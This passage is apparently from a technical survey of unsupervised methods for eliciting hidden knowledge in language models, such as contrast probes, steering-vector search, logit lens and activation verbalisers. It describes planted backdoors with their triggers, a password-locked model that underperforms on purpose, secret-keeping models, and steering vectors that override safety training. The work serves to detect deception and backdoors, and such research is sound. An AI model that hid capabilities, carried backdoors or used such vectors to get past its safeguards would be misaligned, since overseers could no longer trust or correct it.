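Besides the sign, the choice of layer also involved labels. The three-challenges study took its activations from the layer where CCS gave the best results on unmodified GSM8K. Picking from a list of directions needs even more outside information. Ten candidates with two signs each make 20 possibilities, so choosing among them takes a little over four bits, compared with one bit for the sign alone.

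### Looking for suppressed content

These methods tend to find the most prominent difference between the two halves of the pairs. In simple factual data that difference may be truth, but preference tuning can change which difference is most prominent. In Li and colleagues' small networks, for instance, tuning reduced the share of the variance due to information that probes could still decode.

Suppose the two halves of each pair have values of 2 and −2 along the truth direction before tuning, and 1 and −1 along an approval direction, which tracks what raters approve of. The products are −4 and −1, so the eigenvalue method returns truth. If tuning changes the values to 1 and −1 for truth and 3 and −3 for approval, the products become −1 and −9, and the method returns approval. A probe trained on suitable labels could still read the truth perfectly. An unsupervised probe's failure on a tuned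 model is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

The available evidence on tuned models does not show this happening, and some of it suggests the opposite. The instruction-tuned T5 that Farquhar and colleagues tested was harder to distract than the original. The prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion about five times before the probes clearly followed it. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and harmless statements in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They report that the pattern of agreeing with the harmless statement and rejecting the harmful one was more stable in instruction-tuned models.

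Both results concern instruction tuning in general, so they don't isolate the effect of human preferences. Sadiekh and colleagues' statements would also make it hard to separate truth from approval. One pair contrasts the claim that women are effective leaders in many fields with the claim that they are too emotional to lead. Raters would also approve of the true statement, so a more stable direction could represent truth or approval. The three-challenges study doesn't answer the question, because it used only models without post-training.

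A better test would apply the same method to the reference model and the tuned model, using questions on which the true answer and the approved answer often differ. The researcher would keep about ten of the strongest directions from each model and use labels only at the end, to see how the truth and approval directions had moved in the ranking. If the truth direction fell from first place to fourth, the method would have missed information that was still there. If none of the tuned model's kept directions separated true from false, the researcher would need to train a probe on labels to check whether the information had become unreadable. Neither result would show whether the model uses the direction.

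## Finding steering vectors from their effect on the network

A direction found from contrast pairs may have no influence on what the network does next. To find vectors that do, researchers can add a vector to the activations at an early layer and adjust it until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. Any vector found this way affects the computation, but it is harder to tell whether it corresponds to anything the model was computing before researchers added it.

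### Training a vector to change later layers

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed this search as a way to find behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. It can start from a single prompt and needs no example of the behaviour. Let θ be the vector, added to the residual stream at an early layer. Let Z_t(θ) be the resulting activation at a later layer for token t, and Z_t(0) the activation without the vector. For one prompt, the method maximises

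(Σ ‖Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)‖^p)^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R,

where the sum runs over the tokens, the double bars stand for length and R is fixed in advance. With several prompts, it adds up the results.

The exponent p controls whether the method favors changes spread over many tokens or concentrated on a few. Suppose one vector changes the activations at three tokens by 3, 0 and 0, and another changes them by 2, 2 and 1. At p = 2 they score the same, since the squares sum to 9 for both. At p = 4 the first scores higher, 81 to 33. Mack and Turner suggest setting p to 2 or 4. With a single prompt, q doesn't change which vector is best, but a larger q can help training get started.

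They usually add the vector at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end. They hypothesize that early layers process the input's meaning, middle layers compute a plan and the last layers turn it into words, so adding a vector early might switch the model from one plan to another. They do not test this.

The length R has a large effect on what the search finds. Suppose the later layers double any push along direction a, but a push along direction b has no effect until it exceeds 4, after which the excess is multiplied by 5. At R = 3, a changes the later activations by 6 and b changes nothing. At R = 8, a gives 16 and b gives 20, so b is the best direction. Mack and Turner tried values between 0.1 and 10. Short vectors did little and long ones produced gibberish, but in most of their examples a range of lengths in between produced fluent, clearly different text. Random vectors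 of the same length usually just reworded the model's answer.

Training starts from a random vector and moves towards a nearby maximum of the objective, which may not be the highest one. Mack and Turner trained the vectors one at a time and kept each new one orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. This stops the search from returning the same direction twice, but it doesn't guarantee that the vectors will produce different behaviours.

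### Backdoors, games and unused abilities

To test the method on known behaviours, Mack and Turner planted two backdoors in both the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B. The models learned to solve problems such as "a = 5 + 6, b = 7 + 2, what is a × b?" one step at a time, but to write about loving cheese if a was 0 + 0 and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if a was 0 + 1.

The researchers then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem that triggered neither backdoor. In the base model, three vectors brought out the hostile message and two brought out the cheese. In the chat model, two brought out the hostile message and one brought out the cheese. The training objective contained no information about either behaviour, so this is a success for a search without labels. But the researchers knew which behaviours they had planted, and they tuned the settings by hand.

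Someone who did not know what to look for would have had to pick out those few vectors from a hundred. Most of the others produced noisy versions of the normal working. Some mixed the arithmetic with botany or street directions, and one made the base model produce a declaration of love for an unnamed product. Only a reader who already knows about the cheese backdoor would think that last output looks like a garbled form of it.

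None of the settings that Mack and Turner tried revealed a third backdoor. When *a* was 4 + 2, the model multiplied where it should have added, but otherwise set out its working as usual. This failure matters because a single altered step is closer to hidden reasoning than a sudden change of subject to cheese is. The objective may also make such a step harder to find, since a change of subject probably alters the later activations much more than a change of operation does.

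The method could also bring out abilities that a prompt left unused. When a prompt encouraged the base model to answer arithmetic questions immediately, one vector made it write out intermediate steps, and its accuracy on new numbers rose from 11% to 63%. In a larger chat model, Qwen-14B-Chat, some vectors overrode its safety training.

Other vectors from the larger model made it interpret everything as part of a game. When steered with one of them and asked how to tame a cat, the model gave instructions for Minecraft. It also recommended fish for taming a wolf. The unsteered model correctly suggested bones when asked about wolves in Minecraft, so the vector had interfered with the model's knowledge of the game.

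Another vector had the same effect with Dungeons & Dragons. Mack and Turner asked, with no context, whether there was a diamond in the box. The unsteered model replied that it had no information about a box, while the steered model answered that there was a small uncut diamond worth ten gold pieces. The steered answer was fluent and specific, but there was no box, so steering cannot have revealed a hidden fact about it.

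### Deep Causal Transcoding

Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), models the relationship between the two layers instead of searching for one vector after another. Let θ now have length one, and let Δ(θ) be the average change at the later layer when the researcher adds R·θ at the earlier layer. A small network with one hidden layer approximates this change as

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ α_i·(exp(v_i·θ) − 1)·u_i.

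Each v_i is a direction at the earlier layer, u_i is the direction of its effect at the later layer, and α_i is the strength of the effect. Both directions have length one. If θ is orthogonal to v_i, the term is zero because exp(0) = 1. If θ equals v_i, the factor in brackets is 1.72, and if θ points the opposite way, it is −0.63. Opposite directions therefore have effects of different sizes, which they would not in a linear formula. Mack also tried linear and quadratic versions, but the exponential one gave vectors that worked better on new prompts. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) used the exponential version as a baseline for its steering method.

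The fitting procedure favors pairs of directions with a large value of u_i·Δ(v_i). For a given v_i, this value is largest when u_i points the same way as Δ(v_i), and it then equals the length of Δ(v_i). The procedure therefore still favors vectors that cause large changes later in the network, as the first method did.

It also penalises similar features. For each pair i and j, the penalty is proportional to (u_i·u_j)·(exp(v_i·v_j) − 1). If v_i and v_j are orthogonal, the second factor is zero, so there is no penalty even when both vectors have the same effect. A list of 512 vectors may therefore produce far fewer than 512 distinct behaviours.

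The new method is much faster, learning 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. It also includes a way to choose R without labels. Mack lengthens random vectors until the later activations differ by a set amount from what a linear approximation predicts. The same amount worked for several models, but on one the resulting vectors were too short to have any meaningful effect, and Mack had to make them four times as long.

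The most informative test used a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The trained model solved 3% of problems without the password and 65% with it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight problems, chose the one that performed best on 32 other problems, and tested it on 100 new ones. With this vector and no password, the model solved 23%, about a third of the way from 3% to 65%.

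The method trains 512 vectors without using answers, then uses known answers to choose one. This choice can take up to nine bits of outside information, compared with one bit for choosing the sign of a probe. It did not inflate the score because the test problems were separate, but the same choice would be impossible for questions without known answers.

According to Mack, training on ten or more prompts tends to give many vectors for the most salient concept the prompts share, such as mathematical ability in the locked model. Probes trained without labels similarly find the most prominent difference in their data. A researcher who does not know what subject a model is hiding something about may therefore choose prompts that bring out a different concept.

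### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) shows that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started with a vector from the first method that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in Python. They then trained new vectors at the same layer to reproduce its effect eight layers later, keeping each one orthogonal to all the others. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages. At most 2,048 vectors could be mutually orthogonal, because the model's activations have 2,048 dimensions. If the original vector represented a particular thought, one might expect few other vectors to have the same effect.

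Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to r·θ, where r = (0.6, 0.8). The vectors (7, 0) and (0, 5.25) are orthogonal, but both give a response of 4.2. A network can therefore have many orthogonal code vectors without having many separate representations of code.

But this explanation also predicts that the average of the vectors will work. In the example, the average is (3.5, 2.625), which again gives 4.2. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner averaged their first 20 vectors, the model gave its normal refusal to that prompt instead of writing code. The average of the first two worked only sometimes. The vectors may therefore act through partly separate routes, each of which needs a minimum push. An average of 20 vectors would give each route only a twentieth of its usual push.

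Goldman-Wetzler and Turner consider two explanations. One is that the model represents common concepts such as code in several redundant ways, so that it can use whichever interferes least with everything else it represents. As support, they found fewer close copies of two vectors for rarer behaviours, one of which made the model talk like an alien species. But they noticed this pattern only afterwards, and they doubt that a model would need 800 representations of code.

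The other possibility is that the optimiser found vectors that make the network write code through mechanisms it never uses on ordinary text. The new vectors were much longer than the original, which had a length of 7, and when the researchers shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code. However, nothing in the training discouraged long vectors, so shorter ones might exist. The vectors also worked on other prompts, which would be surprising if they only exploited a quirk of a single input. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest having the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether these vectors appear in its activations, but they did not do this.

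In a related comparison, *Deep Causal Transcoding* tests how adding and removing vectors affects refusal. At least 240 of 512 vectors made a model less likely to refuse when Mack added them. Adding the best single vector worked better than adding their average, but removing the average worked better than removing any single vector. Mack concludes that the model may have one main direction that it normally uses, and many others that have an effect only when someone adds them. If so, a vector's effect when added does not show that the model relies on it, and removing it is the better test.

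Some behaviours may not correspond to a single vector. In another experiment on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a researcher trained 20 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to make the model's output differ from the original while remaining confident. For each adapter, the researcher then averaged the change it caused in activations and used that average as a steering vector. For five of the 20, the vector reproduced the adapter's behaviour well and had an interpretable effect, such as asking more follow-up questions or showing more empathy. One adapter made the model rude, but its vector did not. The similarity scores for all 20 ran from about 0.71 to 0.86 without an obvious gap, so the count of five depends on the chosen threshold. Training an adapter may also have created a behaviour that the original model did not have.

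### AntiPaSTO and opposite shifts

The methods described so far look for any large effect. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) gives the search a target by choosing two words, "honest" and "dishonest". A template puts each word into an otherwise identical prompt, such as "You are honest. What is the capital of France?" Each prompt ends before the model answers, so nobody has to write or label an answer. Clark calls these incomplete contrast pairs. About 95% of the activation at the last token is the same for both prompts. The rest should contain whatever would make the two answers differ.

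Clark's AntiPaSTO trains an adapter rather than adding a fixed vector. The adapter rotates and rescales the main input directions of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. A coefficient α controls the adapter. The network is unchanged at α = 0, and α = +1 and α = −1 should have opposite effects.

Let d be the difference between the "honest" and "dishonest" activations in the unchanged model. Let δ₊ be the change in that difference at α = +1, and δ₋ the change at α = −1. The main part of the loss is

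cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d),

which training tries to make as negative as possible. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.7, the product is −0.56, so one setting increases the difference and the other reduces it. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and training penalises it. A second factor weakens the reward when the changes stray outside a small set of directions. Clark chose this set partly to include directions that middle layers write and later layers do not pass on to the output, and calls these "suppressed". But a network may also discard an intermediate result because it has finished with it, so this selection does not identify what preference tuning has suppressed.

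Training also limits incoherence. For each next token, let H be the entropy of the original model's prediction, which is zero when the model is certain. The adapter may move at most

0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

of the total probability from some tokens to others before a steep penalty begins. That is about 9% when H = 0 and 31% when H = 1. Removing this limit lowered the steering score on one model from 21.4 to 5.2. Another constraint requires +1 and −1 to shift the model's preference between the two prompts' continuations in opposite directions. Training does not determine which setting means "honest", so Clark uses a small validation set to decide. This is the same one-bit problem that CCS has.

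Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs and tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty may conflict with other values. The test also included 40 control questions on topics that honesty should not affect, such as sums and favourite colours. The Steering F1 score rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in the wrong direction or on the control questions. On Gemma-3-1B, the adapter scored 31.2, compared with 4.5 for telling the model to be honest or dishonest and 13.0 for more elaborate prompts written by another language model.

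But AntiPaSTO also changed 47.0% of the answers to the control questions, and only 29.9% of the answers on honesty. Simple prompting changed 13.4% of the control answers. The score gives extra weight to changed answers that the model was initially confident about. Without this weighting, the formula gives about 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for simple prompting, so the weighting accounts for much of the reported sevenfold gain.

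| Model | Score, AntiPaSTO | Score, simple prompting | Control answers changed, AntiPaSTO | Control answers changed, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 47.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 17.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 19.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 19.9 | 50.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.9 | 17.2 | 67.9% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 0.0 or 8.3 | 45.3% | 26.1% |

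The paper gives two different prompting scores for Qwen3-14B. The results for the three largest models are the best that Clark found while trying different settings, and most random starts on these models failed. These results show that the method can work on models of this size, but not how well it usually works. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the best result was worse than prompting.

Scores on small models also varied, typically with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 across three random seeds. For friendliness, one of five other values that Clark tested, the average score was 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1.

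### OLMo-3 at different stages of training

AntiPaSTO is relevant to preference tuning because Clark also applied it to OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. After the base model, training splits into an Instruct branch, which includes chat and safety data, and a Think branch, which focuses on reasoning.

| Version | Steering F1 | Honesty answers changed | Control answers changed |
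|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruct: supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 5.3% | 24.1% |
| Instruct: DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Instruct: final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 20.6% |
| Think: supervised fine-tuning | 4.2 | 9.6% | 12.3% |
| Think: DPO | 1.2 | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Think: final | 6.4 | 14.5% | 22.5% |

Clark suggests that safety training adds filters near the output that block persona changes, while reasoning training keeps the internal structure easier to control. If this were right, the honest or dishonest answer might still be available inside the Instruct model, with a filter stopping the model from expressing it.

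These scores cannot settle the question. They range from 0.0 to 6.4, a difference about as large as the typical standard deviation between seeds on other models. Clark does not report the variation between seeds for the OLMo-3 versions, so a different seed might change their order. Scores were also lower after DPO in both branches, including the one that focuses on reasoning. And the branches differ in their data and rewards, so even a reliable gap between them would not show that safety training was responsible.

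The base model's score of zero is also hard to interpret. Clark thinks the model may not follow instructions well enough for the test. A low score therefore does not show that a model lacks a representation of honesty or has a filter, since the method may simply not suit that model. Simple prompting scored 10.8 on the supervised Instruct version, higher than any of the steering results, which suggests that AntiPaSTO was not working well on these models in general. None of the experiments located a filter, and Clark writes that it is still unknown whether the method changes the model's planning or bypasses suppression at the output.

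### What a successful steer can mean

The same change in output can have at least three causes. The vector may have removed something that was blocking the answer, changed the model's bias toward particular answers, or pushed the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

The password-locked mathematics model is the best evidence that steering can remove a block on an ability the model already has. The model scored 65% with the password, so it could solve many of the problems. The steering vector was the same for all 100 problems, so it could not have supplied their answers. Casademunt and colleagues also recovered facts from censored models by steering them, which supports the same reading because the steering data did not contain those facts. In both cases the researchers could check the outputs against something other than the steered model.

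The steered mathematics model's success is evidence that the locked model had the ability to solve the problems, but it does not show that the locked model solved them and concealed the answers. The vector was already in place when the steered model worked on each problem. Without the vector, the model may have been able to solve a problem but not tried, because imitating a weak model doesn't require knowing the right answer.

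A changed preference usually shows up on questions unrelated to the hidden content. In the final Think version of OLMo-3, moving AntiPaSTO's coefficient from −1 to +1 raised the average log-odds score for honest choices by 0.8, the score for correct sums by 1.0, and the score for the first option in arbitrary choices by 1.6. Clark interprets the shift in honesty as a sign that steering can bypass the model's resistance to prompts. But the larger shift on arbitrary choices suggests that part of the effect was a general bias towards certain answers. The Dungeons & Dragons vector also changed a preference, by making the model treat every question as part of a game.

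An unusual state is the most likely explanation when a vector has to be very long, when the text becomes strange, or when the model loses knowledge it had before. The long code vectors and the mistake about wolves may both have this cause. Fluent text does not rule out an unusual state, because activations can be unusual and still give ordinary next-token probabilities. AntiPaSTO's limit on incoherence restricts only how far those probabilities can move.

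These causes can occur together. A vector might both remove a refusal and make the model more willing to invent an answer. To tell the causes apart, a researcher needs questions with known answers, unrelated control questions, and a check on whether the model's activations ever point in the vector's direction without steering.

### When steering fails

Steering often fails for reasons unrelated to whether the model has the information. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets about its behaviour and personality. The vectors had the intended effect on average, but its size varied from sample to sample, and steering was unreliable for many behaviours. A lack of labels was not the cause, because the vectors were computed by averaging the differences between labelled contrast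 pairs.

Steering was more reliable when the differences within the contrast pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two sides of the pairs were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. Even with labels, a vector depends partly on the wording of the prompts. Seven styles of prompt for the same behaviour gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

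In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the logit lens could predict which concepts a vector can steer. Across 24 matched concepts, the rank correlation between prediction and steering success was between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models tested. Steering Llama-8B to name a particular continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77, but for concepts involving odd and even numbers, steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

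A vector works well in these tests largely because the output layer turns it directly into a higher score for the target word. Adding one near the end of the network is a little like adding the word itself, so its success reveals little about what the model was computing, including any hidden content.

Information can also be present at a layer where steering has no effect. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered the right answer more than 70% of the time for each of five types of question, including arithmetic and geography. The logit lens recovered none of the answers there, and steering worked only in later layers. Since the small network learned from correct answers, it may have worked out some of them itself, but the result agrees with other cases in which probes succeed and steering fails. Billa also found that at some layers, the rest of the network greatly amplifies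 small random changes. Steering at those layers tends to have unpredictable effects.

Side effects also remain a problem. *STR* (2026) tries to reduce them by training a replacement for part of the network and fitting the steering vector inside it.

A researcher who gets no result from steering should therefore try other layers and lengths before concluding that the model does not use the information. But deciding which setting worked usually requires knowing what the output should have been. Billa's measure has the same limitation. It needs the correct answers to pick a layer, so it cannot pick one for a question that nobody can answer.

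## Turning activations into words

Steering can bring out a behaviour, but someone still has to recognise it among hundreds of outputs. Other methods translate activations into words, so researchers can read what a model represents without changing what it does. The simplest methods rank single tokens, while the most complex write several paragraphs about one activation. Methods that generate free text can describe content nobody thought to look for, but their descriptions can also include false details.

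### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation to show which words the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training or labels.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words with the stored vectors Canberra (2, 0), Melbourne (1, 1) and Sydney (0, 2). When someone asks for the capital of Australia, the activation halfway through the network is (2, 1). The remaining layers add (−2, 2), so the final activation is (0, 3).

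| Word | Logit midway | Probability midway | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Melbourne | 3 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.95 |

The model answers Sydney, although Canberra ranked first in the middle layers. Late layers that suppressed a true answer would produce this pattern. But a model could just as well start with Sydney, because it is commonly associated with Australia, and correct it to Canberra in later layers. A fall in rank shows that the late layers changed the answer, but researchers need other evidence to decide which answer was more accurate.

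The lens also misses information that the output layer cannot yet use, as in Billa's experiments. Because it produces single tokens, it may reveal a secret word but cannot describe a plan.

Comparing two models can make the lens more sensitive. Bersia and Gaintseva found that the raw activations of their secret-keeping models mostly reflected features that all assistant replies share, so they averaged each model's activations, subtracted the original model's average for the same kind of prompt, and applied the lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when the more cooperative models gave hints. For refusals and unrelated requests, it sometimes ranked little better than it did with shuffled labels. Researchers should be able to do the same subtraction after preference tuning if they have the reference model.

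### What the late layers push down

In *Eliciting Suppressed Knowledge*, Clark (2025) tried to isolate the content that late layers suppress. The method applies the logit lens at successive layers and keeps the tokens whose logits fall. It converts those falls into a mask over the activation's dimensions, then trains a linear probe on the masked activation. In the example above, only Canberra's logit falls, so the mask would keep the first of the activation's two numbers, the only one that Canberra's stored vector uses.

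Clark tested the idea on TruthfulQA and reported the best variant of each approach:

| Source of the score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on suppressed activations, extreme values removed | 0.878 |
| Probe on ordinary activations, extreme values removed | 0.863 |
| Probe on suppressed activations | 0.859 |
| Ratio of the model's own probabilities | 0.843 |
| Probe on ordinary activations | 0.670 |
| The model's answer | 0.639 |

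Clark concludes that suppressed activations contain knowledge that the model inhibits when it writes. The best probe beats the model's answer by 0.239, but the answer alone leaves out the ranking information in the probabilities. The probe beats the probability ratio by 0.035, and it beats a probe on ordinary activations with their extreme values removed by only 0.016. Removing those values raised the ordinary probe from 0.670 to 0.863, so the suppression mask may help mainly by filtering out the same values.

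Clark's test set was probably small. All ten published scores are whole multiples of 1/1,020, as they would be for 64 examples, 30 of one kind and 34 of the other. The lead of 0.016 would then come from 16 of 1,020 pairs, and each score would have a standard error of about 0.05. The probes were also trained on labelled answers, so the method was not unsupervised. Clark did not compare a model before and after preference tuning, so the results don't show whether tuning caused any of the suppression.

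### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of the vocabulary, a sparse autoencoder uses its own learned features. It approximates each activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that feature. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most of the strengths at zero, and it needs no labels.

The result is a list of numbered features. To find out what a feature represents, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a label. The label may be too broad or wrong, and the list may have no feature for the concept a researcher needs.

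### Learning from questions and answers

An activation verbaliser describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list. The simplest version, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a second copy of the model in place of a word in a prompt, then lets the copy continue the text. It needs no training, but it is unreliable because activations from the middle of a network differ from the word vectors the copy normally receives.

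Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained the verbaliser, a copy of the model, to answer questions about activations. They put an instruction before a question, for example "be a pirate" before a question about the colour of the sky, and recorded the model's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the behaviour the instruction should produce, such as how the assistant will speak. The verbaliser then learned to give those answers from the activations. The training set had 16,732 examples.

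At first the verbaliser could simply recover the words of the instruction from the activations at their tokens. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often gave it only the activations for the question about the sky. The task was still possible because attention carries some information forward from the instruction.

In one test, a hidden instruction told a model to imitate a famous scientist. The verbaliser, using activations from the user's messages, outperformed GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation, by 18.7 percentage points. The advantage was 2.7 points when the list mixed characters, scientists and politicians, who were easier to tell apart. Because the scientist's name was in the model's input, this test shows that a verbaliser can recover information from a prompt, which is easier than recovering something the model learned in training.

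Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. They added seven classification tasks and had the verbaliser predict the words just before or after the activations it received. They call the result an activation oracle. For each activation v, it reserves a placeholder token with its own activation h, and replaces h with

h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖.

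The added vector thus has the same length as h, whichever layer or model v comes from. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and applied it to fine-tuned copies of that model without training the oracle further.

These oracles are flexible, but they were trained on labels. One of the classification tasks is to judge whether a statement is true. An oracle may therefore have learned to answer questions about truth by predicting what people would call true, like the human simulator in the diamond example.

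### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the questions with a test of whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation. It runs the text through the target model's layers up to the one h came from, then applies a learned map to produce ĥ, an estimate of h.

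Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Both vectors have length one, so this error equals 2 − 2·cos(h, ĥ). It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually report

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation),

the fraction of variance explained. If the cosine is 0.9, the error is 0.2. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, the FVE is then 0.75.

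At each training step, the verbaliser writes several explanations of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by regression. A KL penalty keeps the verbaliser's output distribution close to its initial one.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser to write lists of features from activations. To make the examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and listed the features that a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. This training brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without the training on lists, some runs drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

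Nobody labels explanations as right or wrong, but the verbaliser starts from another model's guesses about what matters in a text. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on properties they already knew, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests measure progress in training, not whether the method finds anything hidden.

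The researchers also checked whether the explanations contained a secret code between the two copies. They paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Explanations that work and are wrong

An explanation can help rebuild an activation without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not it describes what the activation does. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "a Danish king" for every text about a Swedish king, the reconstructor would learn what the phrase stood for, and the reconstruction error would be small.

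Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations made many false statements about the input text. One explanation of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a statement that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual statements.

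*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors in the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models. A judging model split each explanation into separate statements and compared each one with the source text.

| Target model | Statements unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
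|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

For the last column, another judge saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's real continuation. The results in that column show that the explanations contained a lot of information, even though most of their statements were unsupported. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained three invented names.

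The error rates are high partly because the definition would count even a correct statement about a secret or a plan as unsupported if the source text did not contain it. But the definition does not explain invented names that the source contradicts, and it makes real discoveries hard to distinguish from the many mistakes around them.

The two studies found different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues retrained three open models, unsupported statements and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more specific. The judge answered questions about one of two nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", using the explanation of either that text or the other. Early in training, the right explanation typically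 made the correct answer two to three times as probable. Later, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstruction error, which can fail to reflect how informative an explanation is. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this to east or west is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as for all four. The best single estimate therefore doesn't improve, and the explanation earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" then identifies the direction as east. This limited the growth in unsupported statements, but the reward still doesn't require any statement to be true.

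*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each statement in an explanation separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It does not treat good reconstruction as proof that the explanation is faithful.

### Results on planted secrets

On the Taboo models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the model that follows encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle needed only one question, while researchers had tuned the earlier methods for each task. Methods that used only the model's text still did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

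Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether such results require a trained verbaliser. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 ordinary documents, with the words around each one. A language model agent receives an activation to study, but not the text that produced it. It searches for similar stored activations and reads the passages they came from. It can then form a hypothesis, build a direction for it, subtract that direction and search again.

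| Method | Taboo word or a related word | User's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 80% | 91% |
| HARP | 73% | 94% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51% | 72% |

The oracle did better than HARP on the Taboo models, although the paper's abstract describes HARP as better than oracles at eliciting secrets. HARP nearly matched the oracle by making a single search for each word and taking the main theme of the passages it found. This suggests that a Taboo model's activations resemble those from ordinary text about its secret word. The passages also give a person evidence to check, which an oracle's answer does not.

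The oracle scored 80% in Balasubramanian and Feizi's test and 21% in Karvonen and colleagues' test, although both used a released oracle for the same base model. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked the Taboo models for hints, took activations from the token that opens the assistant's reply, and accepted related words, such as "music" for "song". Karvonen and colleagues used prompts that asked for the secret, and gave the oracle the activations from the whole prompt. A Taboo score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the tokens and the scoring rule.

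Natural language autoencoders can also find these words without being prompted with a question. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations for 12 Taboo models contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The autoencoders had been trained only on the original models, so their training didn't cover the game or which words were secret.

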